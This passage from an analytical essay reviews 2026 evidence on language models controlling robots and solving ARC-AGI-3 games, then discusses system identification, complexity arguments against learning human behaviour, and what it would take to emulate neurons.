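The scores on the first three benchmarks are nearly perfect, but the conditions were favourable. On four of the SIMPLE tasks, the package raised Astra's success from 70.8 to 90.8 per cent. Astra could therefore do most, but not all, of this work without seeing any demonstrations. The last column also can't be compared fairly with the robot policies' published scores, which come from the usual step limit. Some of those policies might also have done better with ten times as many steps.

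The simulator also paused for as long as Astra needed to compute. RoboDojo's usual limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, but Astra's computation took 55 minutes on average. Astra was slow, like Shakey, and the pauses meant that its surroundings were specially prepared too.

Astra controlled robots better when its commands resembled ordinary language. In a separate RoboDojo experiment without the package, it succeeded in 18.1 per cent of trials when it named directions and distances, 15.6 per cent when it gave exact gripper positions, and 9.7 per cent when it set the joint angles. The model seems to work out where the gripper should go more reliably than the joint angles needed to move it there.

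A robot policy can supply some of the skill that a general-purpose model lacks. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robotics company Galbot, compared Astra alone, the robot policy π0.5 alone, and a pairing in which Astra reviewed and corrected the policy's movements. On ten tasks from the RoboLab benchmark that mostly involved picking things up and putting them down with one arm, Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, the pairing in 46 and the policy alone in 18. Cai and colleagues measured a 57 per cent success rate for Astra on RoboLab, so these ten tasks may have been unusually easy.

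The ranking was different on ten tasks for simulated hands with fingers. Astra alone averaged 16.6 points out of 100, the policy 44.2 and the pairing 61.6. The policy had trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, and Astra's corrections made up only about 12 per cent of the pairing's movements. Training on robot data had evidently given the policy some skill with fingers that Astra lacked. Astra helped by detecting and correcting mistakes, for example by sending the hand back to an object that had moved.

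华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news article, reports a similar division in another simulated test. Four leading general-purpose models beat specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a policy called Paimon on jobs such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands, so one instruction supplied know-how that Dreyfus might have expected to come only from practice.

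### Practising with a humanoid

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested how well models use their own practice, rather than demonstrations, which they may copy closely. It gave them control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised in five scenes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then performed the task in ten new scenes, with a different room, lighting and layout. Details of the task also changed, so notes about which piano keys to press would not help with a new melody.

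Some tasks required the model to work out an answer before moving. It had to play a given melody on a toy piano, find and make a checkmating move in chess, or add a number on an abacus. In others, the robot had to walk, carry a box to a shelf, put a dish in a dishwasher, load laundry into a washing machine, fit a part onto a cart, pour water through a coffee dripper, or water some plants.

A November version of GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in 41. Astra succeeded every time on the piano, abacus and cart tasks, and every model completed the walking task every time. But in 90 attempts by all the models together, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the machine.

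Success at the abacus and failure at the laundry fit Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is often easier for machines than everyday movement. Contact with objects cannot fully explain the failures, because the cart task succeeded and required pushing a part fully into place. Cloth changing shape cannot fully explain them either, because the task with dishes, which are rigid, also failed.

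### Real robots

Cai and colleagues' trials on eight real robots support Brooks's demand for physical proof. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials, about as reliably as in simulation. It folded cloth in two of four trials on one robot, and found its way to a target and completed a search in 9 of 23 trials on another. It failed in all 11 attempts to insert a plug, on three robots.

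Astra also had less help in the real-world trials than in simulation. It had no demonstrations, and the researchers normally allowed it an hour of real time instead of extra steps. This loss of help explains some of the gap between simulated and real results. With one pair of robotic hands, Astra failed all three attempts to grasp an object, then succeeded in all three when people had written basic grasping movements for it.

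Other problems came from the hardware. A plug that met too much resistance could trigger a protective stop and end the trial. Astra also received no direct reading of the load on one hand's finger joints, which stalled during repeated grasps. The hand heated up to 62°C, the limit at which Astra had set it to stop. A person with numb hands would also struggle with a plug, so these failures do not show whether Astra lacked skill or only the necessary sensations.

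In one successful test, Astra had to put a flower in a vase, but the camera on the arm holding the stem could not see the vase's opening. Astra moved the robot's other arm until that arm's camera had a clear view, then inserted the flower. Cai and colleagues point out that human operators usually watch a robot from outside, so recorded demonstrations rarely include moving a camera to see better. This makes the success hard to explain as copying. Astra used movement to get information, which is one of the main things that supporters of embodiment say a passive observer cannot learn to do.

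Speed remains a severe limitation. On a real humanoid, Astra spent about 90 per cent of each run computing, and a single handling task took more than an hour. Galbot's researchers needed 250 model calls of about 40 seconds each, nearly three hours in total, for 30 seconds of simulated walking. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced requires about 83 commands a second, but the models they tested took a few seconds to produce each command. Faster chips and smaller models may close some of this gap. For now, a general-purpose model has to leave balance and other quick reactions to a separate controller.

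Cost is also a problem. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, reports that language models now hold the top two places in its index. But in one benchmark that uses real robots, the leading language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. Playground calculates that the model would complete about nine in ten of these tasks within a year if progress continued at its pace since September, or about a quarter at the pace of the previous two years. The faster estimate projects a year of progress from only three months, so the slower one deserves at least as much attention.

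### Breakfast in a world that does not pause

Cai and colleagues also built a simulated apartment in which time keeps passing while the model computes. Astra controlled a robot there without demonstrations. It was asked to do tasks such as making breakfast, and it did badly. This test is close to the kitchen test that Gary Marcus proposed for general intelligence.

In one run, it correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set. The decision took eight seconds, but the burner stayed on for about 90 seconds after the egg set, and the egg charred. In another, it opened a refrigerator to put away some milk, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for almost eight minutes. It also kept pushing a tap that it needed to turn, until the sink overflowed.

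Slowness explains the failure with the egg, but not the ones with the tap or the refrigerator. Astra surely had access to the facts that taps turn and refrigerator doors should be closed, since many texts mention both. But it failed to use this knowledge while doing something else, or to change its approach when pushing did not work. The researchers chose these few episodes to illustrate typical failures, so the episodes do not show how often such mistakes happen. They are still better evidence of a practical weakness than a failed plug insertion, because closing a door does not require delicate touch.

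### How much of the skill came from robot data

If general-purpose models learned to control robots from text and pictures alone, their success would be strong evidence that physical skill doesn't require a body during training. But their developers may also have trained them on robot data.

Playground compared robot scores with coding scores for 21 language models. These models control robots by writing code, so those that are better at coding should also be better at robotics. They generally were, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The models released before October, including the first GPT-6 Astra, mostly had robot ratings close to what their coding scores predicted, which suggests that much of their robot skill came with general ability.

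The newest leaders, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are rated 382 and 190 points higher than their coding scores predict. In this index, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival. Accounting for general intelligence scores changes these gaps little. Playground believes developers have been fine-tuning their models for robot use, but acknowledges that public results cannot establish the cause.

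The explanation is plausible. From the first GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2, the model's average coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86, while its robot rating rose by 317 points. Better vision could also have raised the robot rating, since Berman and colleagues found that a simple cursor could multiply a model's success several times. Even the first version might have learned from robot recordings, because OpenAI already employed people working on robotics. The earlier models are therefore better evidence than the newest ones that robot skill can come from general training, but neither group is conclusive.

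### Learning unfamiliar games by acting

Robot tests measure the ability to work out an unfamiliar situation together with the ability to move accurately. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract, turn-based games, tests the first ability and requires almost none of the second. Players receive no instructions and have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. In some of the games a figure walks around a grid and carries objects, but the player doesn't have to manage balance or weight, so playing is closer to using software than to having a body.

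*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that the September model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure.

The difference comes from what the model retains between moves. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations instead of losing them. Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent with this memory at every reasoning setting, even with extra reasoning turned off, compared with 17.5 to 62.7 per cent without it. Astra could therefore work out nearly all the games, and its lower scores came mainly from trouble keeping useful notes.

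ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under the standard conditions, which also allow a fairer comparison between companies. The adapted set-up is more appropriate for comparing models with people, because human players remember more than a page of notes from one move to the next.

With that set-up, Astra was also efficient. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra turned what it saw into a compact private notation for objects, rules and plans, the kind of explicit internal model that Brooks had hoped to do without.

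These results are good evidence for Ma and Narayanan's view that an agent without a body can learn about causes by acting. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that solving them proves AGI. The model tested was already highly capable, so the results do not show how it became able to learn so efficiently.

### General ability before a body

GPT-6 Astra's intellectual work is evidence against the developmental version of the embodiment requirement. The model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and OpenAI says it had already helped solve long-standing open problems. It acquired these abilities without a robot body, and people connected it to robots afterwards, which is the reverse of the order Brooks thought necessary.

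Astra's training gave it the ability to use images, so it is not a mind without senses. If its developers also trained it on recordings of robots, it learned something from bodies, though learning from recordings differs from choosing a movement and seeing the result. If they let it practise in simulation, it would have had a simulated body, which would weaken the evidence that human-level intelligence doesn't need one. It would still be odd to attribute the model's mathematical ability to that practice unless models without it did worse at mathematics.

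General-purpose models' weakness at tasks involving cloth, plugs and fingers lends more support to the view that intelligence needs a body, but training on robots has not solved these problems either. In Cai and colleagues' RoboDojo experiments, the robot policy π0.5 alone succeeded in 6.9 per cent of trials, even after fine-tuning on the benchmark. The general-purpose model Astra alone succeeded in 15.6 per cent without demonstrations and 29.7 per cent with them, and the two together succeeded in 54.2 per cent. Training a policy on movement clearly helps, but it helps much more when the policy is paired with a model that was trained mostly on other data and can detect when a movement has gone wrong.

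## What theory says can be recovered from inputs and outputs

The reverse-engineering argument assumes that researchers can discover by measurement how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs. Engineers use the term "system identification" for the general task of working out what is inside a sealed box from its inputs and outputs. External tests can never guarantee a mechanistic match. They can in principle produce a behavioural match, but only with an impossible number of tests or some prior knowledge of what kind of thing the box contains.

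### Two machines with identical behaviour

The mathematician Edward Moore published the basic results in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). Like the systems in Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, his machines have an internal state that changes with each input and determines the output, but the number of possible states is limited.

A machine that reports whether it has received an odd number of 1s needs only two states, even and odd. A 1 switches its state, a 0 leaves it unchanged, and the machine outputs 1 whenever it is in the odd state. A second machine counts the 1s but returns to zero at every fourth 1. It has four states, numbered 0 to 3, and outputs 1 when its count is 1 or 3.

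| Input | Two-state machine | Four-state machine | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | even | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | odd | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | even | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | even | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | odd | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | even | 0 | 0 |

The two machines give the same outputs for every input sequence, because dropping four 1s from the count never changes whether the total is odd or even. The four-state machine is in different states after one 1 and after three, but this difference never affects its output. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, each machine simulates the other, but neither emulates the other, because two states cannot be matched one-to-one with four.

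Moore proved that if a machine can get from any of its states to any other, essentially only one of the machines that behave like it has the fewest states. A tester with unlimited time could work out this smallest machine. But the machine being tested may be larger, and a brain almost certainly isn't the smallest machine with its behaviour, since evolution leaves spare and vestigial parts.

Matching inputs and outputs can therefore reproduce a machine's behaviour without guaranteeing the same mechanism. A tester who picks the wrong one of these two machines still gets every output right. The difference matters to someone who wants an emulation or wants to predict the effects of damage. A fault that stops the count from going from 2 to 3 has no exact counterpart in the two-state machine.

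### What a finite experiment leaves open

Moore's other results do limit behavioural matches, because no finite experiment can rule out a different machine that would have given the same outputs so far but will behave differently later. For example, a third machine might act like the other two until it receives one particular sequence of 100 inputs, then reverse its outputs until it receives the sequence again. A tester who had never entered that sequence would not know the machine was different.

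A tester who knew that the machine had at most ten states could rule this out, because recognising the sequence takes about a hundred states. Moore showed that a long enough experiment can identify a machine's behaviour if the tester knows an upper limit on its number of states and the machine has no dead ends. For a brain, such a limit would be too high to help. If each of a person's 86 billion neurons were either on or off, the brain would have 2 to the power of 86 billion possible states.

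A copy of a particular person also has to start in the right state, with that person's memories. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* restates Moore's theorem about a four-state machine. For any two of its states, some experiment can tell them apart, but no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. Three of the states give the same output, so the tester has to enter something to distinguish them. Entering a 0 sends states 1 and 3 to the same next state, and entering a 1 does this to states 1 and 2, so either input destroys information the tester may need. Someone with several identical copies could try a different input on each, which is easy with software but impossible with a person, who remembers being questioned.

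It also matters whether the learner can choose the inputs. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin gave an efficient method for recovering the smallest machine, but the learner must be able to choose inputs, restart the machine and get a counterexample whenever its guess is wrong. Theorists believe that no efficient method exists in general for a learner that only sees examples chosen by someone else. This supports Ma and Narayanan's view that interaction, with or without a body, teaches an agent things it could not easily learn by watching.

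### The table that nobody could write

The most direct way to copy behaviour would be to list the correct output for every possible history of inputs. With 100 binary inputs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ histories, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. The optic nerve from one eye has about a million fibres, so even if each fibre only fired or stayed silent, that eye alone would give the brain about a million binary inputs at a single moment.

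The philosopher Ned Block used such a table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. It could pass an hour-long Turing test without working anything out. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as the behaviour.

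If Block is right, premise 5 of the reverse-engineering argument, that intelligence is a matter of what the brain does with its inputs and outputs, is false as a definition. This matters little for machines anyone could build, though, because the list would be far too long to store.

Any practical copy therefore has to generalise, giving correct outputs for histories that nobody recorded, and this requires a rule much shorter than the table. The machine that detects odd numbers, for example, needs only two states to give the correct answer for all 2¹⁰⁰ histories. The difficulty is finding the rule. A good cipher is a short program that runs quickly for anyone who has the key, but its designers make sure that nobody can work out the key from examples of its output. A brain's behaviour could likewise follow a short rule that is practically impossible to learn from its inputs and outputs.

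### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists argued that learning human behaviour is impossibly hard in this way. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like machine by learning from data. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution *D*, each one pairing a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

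Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of human-like behaviours in situation *s*, and *n* measures how much information is needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The program only has to beat chance by a margin ε(*n*) that does not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success doesn't shrink too quickly either.

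The data also contain no errors, she may use any learning method anyone will ever invent, and van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. They argue that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy data.

Their proof depends on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives sample inputs with yes-or-no answers. It is guaranteed that either some short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the solver must determine which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class that includes many scheduling and routing puzzles.

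Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could feed it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and behaviours, test the resulting program on new samples, and repeat many times. A perfect program would have to exist if the best of the resulting programs beat chance, and almost certainly would not exist if none did. This procedure would quickly solve a problem that supposedly has no fast solution, so no such learning method can exist.

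Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in a vast number of situations. They extend this conclusion to large parts of human thinking, such as language and perception. They also argue that nobody could model the mind piece by piece, because anyone who could put the pieces back together efficiently would have solved the whole problem. If this were correct, it would seriously undermine any plan to divide a brain into parts and learn each one from examples of its behaviour.

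The result assumes that no fast method solves NP-hard problems, even one that makes random choices and occasionally errs. As of December 2026, nobody has announced such a method. A practical one would break much of the cryptography that protects the internet. The proof also has a more serious problem that doesn't depend on this assumption.

### What the proof leaves out

According to *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), *D* stands for two things. It is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be almost any distribution a computer could sample from efficiently, including the artificial ones in Perfect-vs-Chance. A method that worked on human behaviour might fail on those artificial distributions, and then it could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

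To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. Every step still holds, which would make learning to label the photographs intractable, yet neural networks had learned to do it well by 2012. The same reasoning would also imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

The theorem establishes that no learning method works quickly on every pattern that a short program can produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It doesn't establish whether human behaviour is one of the difficult patterns, just as a type of puzzle can be difficult in general without every puzzle of that type being difficult. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people writing English mostly follow its grammar.

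Learning methods can use such structure. Convolutional neural networks apply the same small filters across an entire picture, which helps them recognise images because objects look much the same wherever they appear. Researchers call this kind of built-in preference an inductive bias. Children come to behave in recognisably human ways within a few years, from limited examples, presumably because their brains have suitable biases. Nobody has proved that engineers cannot find biases that work as well.

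A defender could reply that people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, including encryption, so human behaviour contains patterns that nobody can learn. Guerzhoy answers that learning may be much easier if the record includes the working. If the record leaves out the working and the secret key, the machine will fail, but any person given the same record would fail too, so this failure would not put the machine below human level.

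Guerzhoy's objection defeats the claim to have proved that human-like AI is intractable but, as Guerzhoy acknowledges, it doesn't show that learning human behaviour is easy. The performance of actual systems is better evidence of how hard it is. The theorem's standard is so low that language models seem to meet it easily on ordinary text, where they choose each word from tens of thousands of possibilities and are right far more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues respond that systems look human-like only in undemanding tests. They can also fairly say that their theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex, so no single success could refute it. But they predicted that performance could not scale up, and so far it has improved on longer and more complex tasks.

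Even a corrected proof would be about imitating people, not matching their abilities. A chess program that beats every grandmaster plays differently from a human in many positions because it plays better. The proof also wouldn't apply to someone who looked inside people's brains, since Dr. Ingenia only sees what people do.

### Complex systems and imperfect copies

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from the physics of the brain in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

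1. The brain is a complex system, whose behaviour depends on its long history and does not settle into stable averages.
2. Mathematics cannot produce a model that predicts such a system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a predictive model.
4. Human-level machine intelligence is therefore impossible.

Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without proving one. They compare it to the halting problem, Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But their evidence is mainly that no existing mathematics can model a brain, along with the opinions of eminent physicists that the revolution needed to change this will never come. A complex-systems textbook they cite rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and describes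 them as "algorithmic".

Rapaport also denies premise 3. Human abilities vary, and a machine only has to perform within the human range, by any method. A self-driving car, for example, does not need a mathematical guarantee of safety to drive as well as a person. This objection is stronger because it would hold even if mathematics never improved.

Landgrebe and Smith's strongest argument is that errors in an approximate model of a complex system grow exponentially. Weather models have this problem, so they cannot predict whether it will rain in a particular town in two months. But they can still simulate realistic weather, with storms that form and move as real storms do. Similarly, exponential errors would prevent a brain model from predicting a particular person's every action, but the model might still be just as intelligent as that person.

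Landgrebe and Smith also thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, which counts against this claim. In 2023, Rapaport agreed that statistical learning in neural networks would not be enough by itself and wanted to combine it with programmed common sense. Rapaport now seems to have conceded too much, since systems based mainly on neural networks have helped to solve open problems in mathematics.

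### Trying the methods on known systems

Worst-case theorems do not show how well neuroscientists' methods work in practice. Researchers can test this by applying the methods to a system they already understand.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, while it ran video games. One method they borrowed from neuroscience was lesioning, which means disabling part of a brain to see which abilities disappear. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* reports that removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped every game from starting. Some of the rest were essential to just one game.

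A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs does some basic job, and Donkey Kong happens to be the only one of these games that depends on it. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading, because the designers did not assign transistors to games. Jonas and Kording also tried methods that look for patterns in recorded activity. They found patterns, but not the organisation that an engineer would describe, in which transistors form logic gates and gates form units that add or store numbers.

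This is a strong warning about how little such methods explain, but weaker evidence against copying. The simulation itself came from reverse engineering. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, traced its wiring and combined the wiring with a simple model of a transistor, and the result could run the original games. They could make a working copy without first learning what each part of the chip was for because they knew how its transistors behaved. Neuroscientists do not have an equally simple and reliable model of a neuron.

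A method can also predict well while being wrong about the mechanism. In *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009) connected a Lego robot with two ultrasonic sensors to a network of living cortical neurons in a dish. When a sensor detected an obstacle, equipment stimulated the network, and a program used the order in which certain neurons first fired to steer the robot. The robot avoided obstacles for 1,500 seconds. The researchers had written the steering program, so they knew exactly which feature of the neurons' activity it used.

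They then played the part of a neuroscientist with a different theory, that the important feature was the total number of pulses from the network in each short interval. These totals leave out which neuron fired, although the steering program relied on that information. A standard classifier using only the totals still identified which eye had triggered the response with about 90% accuracy. Marom and colleagues point out that many neuroscientists would have accepted the theory at that level of accuracy.

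The test is easy in that there were only two eyes to choose between, so guessing would be right about half the time. But it shows that information can be present in a signal without the system using it. A decisive experiment would change the order in which neurons fire while keeping the totals the same. If the robot then turned the wrong way, the theory about totals would be false.

Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung ran a larger test of this kind in *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023). Researchers often judge artificial networks as models of the brain by how well the networks' internal activity predicts recordings from neurons. Han, Poggio and Cheung replaced the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew, then checked whether the usual scoring methods could identify the right design among several candidates. The results varied widely and depended heavily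 on factors unrelated to the design, such as which images were used. The scores were also unreliable for identifying broad features of a network's architecture. A high score is therefore evidence that a model carries information similar to the brain's, but only weak evidence that it works the same way.

*The Brain Emulation Challenge*, run by Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, applies the idea to whole reconstructions. Carboncopies generates virtual brain tissue with known wiring and a known function, and supplies the kind of data a laboratory would collect from real tissue, such as simulated electron microscope images. Participants try to rebuild the circuit from these data. The organisers can then score the rebuilt circuit on its structure, its activity over time and whether it performs the original function. The tasks start with highly simplified tissue and become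 more realistic.

If a method failed on virtual tissue like this, there would be little reason to trust it with a real brain. Success would tell us less, because virtual tissue contains only the mechanisms its programmers included. If real neurons depend on something the programmers left out, such as a diffusing gas, we couldn't learn that even from a perfect score.

### What probing inside changes

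Someone could tell the machine with two states from the one with four by looking at the counter, but not by testing them from outside. Access to the inside also makes it much easier to reproduce a system's behaviour. Suppose a circuit takes 100 binary inputs and combines them two at a time, using 99 gates, to give one output. Testing the whole circuit from outside would take 2¹⁰⁰ trials. Each gate has only four possible pairs of inputs, so someone who knew the wiring and could test the gates separately would need just 396 trials to predict the circuit's output for every possible input.

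The experimenter sometimes needs to control the gates' inputs as well as watch the gates, because some combinations of inputs may never occur while the circuit is working normally. Benster suggests reverse engineering a processor by setting the voltages on a transistor and measuring the result, then doing the same with small groups of transistors to find the logic gates, and so on up to units such as adders. Jonas and Kording's lesions could only remove a transistor, a much cruder intervention than choosing its inputs.

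Biologists can already do something similar in small, transparent animals. In 2018 Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues recorded nearly all the neurons in young zebrafish while the fish swam in response to stripes moving beneath them, as if against a current. They then destroyed small groups of neurons whose activity matched the swimming. Destroying neurons in an area that researchers had thought important for swimming made the fish swim more often, which no one would have expected from the recordings alone. The team also stimulated small groups of neurons and observed which others became active. This gives better evidence about causes than finding that two groups tend to be active together.

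The saving from 2¹⁰⁰ trials to 396 depends on the gates having few inputs and no memory. A neuron may have thousands of inputs, and its response depends on what has happened to it before. An experimenter would have to control its internal state as well as the signals reaching it, and would still need a rule that generalised beyond the tests. Probing neurons individually greatly reduces the number of trials only if each neuron's behaviour is much simpler than the whole brain's.

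Schierwagen (2012), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, doubts that a brain can be divided into parts suitable for reverse engineering. Reverse engineers usually assume that each part of a system behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, a property Herbert Simon called near-decomposability. If so, scientists can study the parts separately and then combine the results. Schierwagen argues that this assumption fails for systems whose parts evolved together and interact strongly. In the brain, a function may be spread over many regions, each of which may also serve other functions. He concludes that scientists should stop assuming they can understand and duplicate minds by reverse engineering.

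This is a good objection to copying a brain as a set of large modules, but it is less convincing against copying it neuron by neuron. The transistors in a processor also interact strongly, and one transistor may serve many purposes, but a copy of the processor works because each transistor responds predictably to its inputs. Neurons do not have to be independent either, provided that each one's function is short enough to measure.

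## What measurements of neurons show about how much a copy must include

Whether anyone could copy a brain cell by cell depends on how long a description of what each neuron does has to be. Philosophers usually approach this question by imagining replacing a brain's cells one by one with electronic parts. Physiologists have done a small part of that experiment in lobsters, and other researchers have measured how hard it is to imitate a single neuron.

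### Replacing neurons one at a time

Pylyshyn expected a person to keep talking normally as chips replaced their brain cells. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) describes how the replacement might work. The first chip has tiny transducers that convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, then convert the chip's results back into electrical and chemical signals for the neighbouring neurons. When a second chip replaces one of those neighbours, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so transducers are needed only where chips meet living cells.

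Chalmers uses the story to argue that the person would stay conscious. For intelligence, only an earlier step in his argument matters, that the person would behave the same way throughout. That step is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers chooses a level of detail fine enough to determine everything the person would do. He thinks single neurons are probably fine enough, but he would also replace glia if they turned out to matter.

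So the thought experiment shows what would happen if a chip had the right function, but not whether such a chip is possible. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons, glia and similar materials could have the necessary organisation.

The chip would not have to be perfect, because a neuron doesn't always produce the same output from the same input. Mogensen discusses the suggestion that a replacement only has to give a result within the range that the original might have produced. This makes the chip easier to build, as long as its errors are as random as the neuron's. Small errors that always went in the same direction could add up across billions of chips.

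### What else the chip would have to do

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao argues that few other materials could do a neuron's job, citing diffusing gases, glia and self-modification. She also doubts that the whole neuron is always the right unit. Some dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals, produce local pulses and release chemicals without affecting the cell body. A chip that reproduced only the pulses leaving the cell body would miss this local activity.

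The brain's metabolism and signalling overlap. The molecule ATP, for example, supplies cells with energy, but neurons and glia also release it as a signal. One of its breakdown products, adenosine, also acts on neurons, and caffeine keeps people awake by blocking adenosine's receptors. An electrical chip that replaced a neuron would not need ATP as fuel, but the living cells around it would still be sensitive to the ATP that the neuron used to release. Glia can also affect behaviour quite directly. In fruit flies, glia called astrocytes help control startle responses and movement towards or away from chemicals.

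Cao also notes that neurons grown in a dish develop unusual sets of receptors, and that neurons in brain slices are much more likely to oscillate than those in a living animal. Even careful measurements of these cells may therefore not show how neurons behave in the brain.

Some of these demands apply only while the chip has living neighbours. Once chips have replaced them all, no chip has to release ATP. The copy still has to work out how much ATP a neuron would have released and what effect it would have had, but it can represent the ATP as a number. Cao argues that a mental process has to keep time with other processes and with the surroundings. This seriously constrains a chip in a living brain, but a complete simulation could run slowly without losing the timing if its simulated surroundings ran equally slowly.

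The objection now depends on how many influences a specification has to include, which an argument about materials can't establish. Cao quotes a reply from the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who notes that living cells keep their functions stable although their materials change constantly, much as a tornado keeps its shape while air moves through it. The patterns that matter may therefore exist at some intermediate scale, above the molecules. Cao agrees that a description at that scale would be valuable but is less confident that one exists.

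### A network that imitates one neuron

In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its inputs, some positive and some negative, and sends out a pulse when the total passes a threshold. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how far a more realistic neuron departs from this. They used a detailed simulation of a rat pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex. The simulation divides the dendrites into many compartments and includes a dozen kinds of ion channel, the pores that let electric current in and out of the cell. They fed it random input pulses, recorded its output every millisecond, and trained artificial neural networks to predict that output from the inputs alone.

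A network with a single hidden unit could imitate the simple adding neuron, but the detailed neuron needed a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. This larger network accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the neuron's voltage. Its AUC for predicting pulses was 0.991, meaning that, given a randomly chosen millisecond with a pulse and another without, it would rate the first as more likely to contain a pulse 99.1 per cent of the time. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021), the published version reported a depth of five to eight layers.

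Most of the difficulty in predicting the cell came from its NMDA receptors. These let in more current when the nearby membrane is already active, so the effect of one input depends on whether nearby inputs are active. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer predicted the cell just as well.

The size of the network needed to imitate a neuron depends on the network's design as well as on the neuron, so needing a deep network doesn't show that each cortical neuron is as complicated as one. Beniaguev and colleagues warned that a much smaller network might be enough, and Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) found several in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. They used the same simulated neuron and the same standard of accuracy, and counted the parameters that each design needed.

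| Design of the imitating network | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Deep convolutional network, as in the original experiment | About 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| Spieler and colleagues' model, with slowly fading memories | 53,000 |
| The same model, first adding up neighbouring inputs on each branch | 8,000 |

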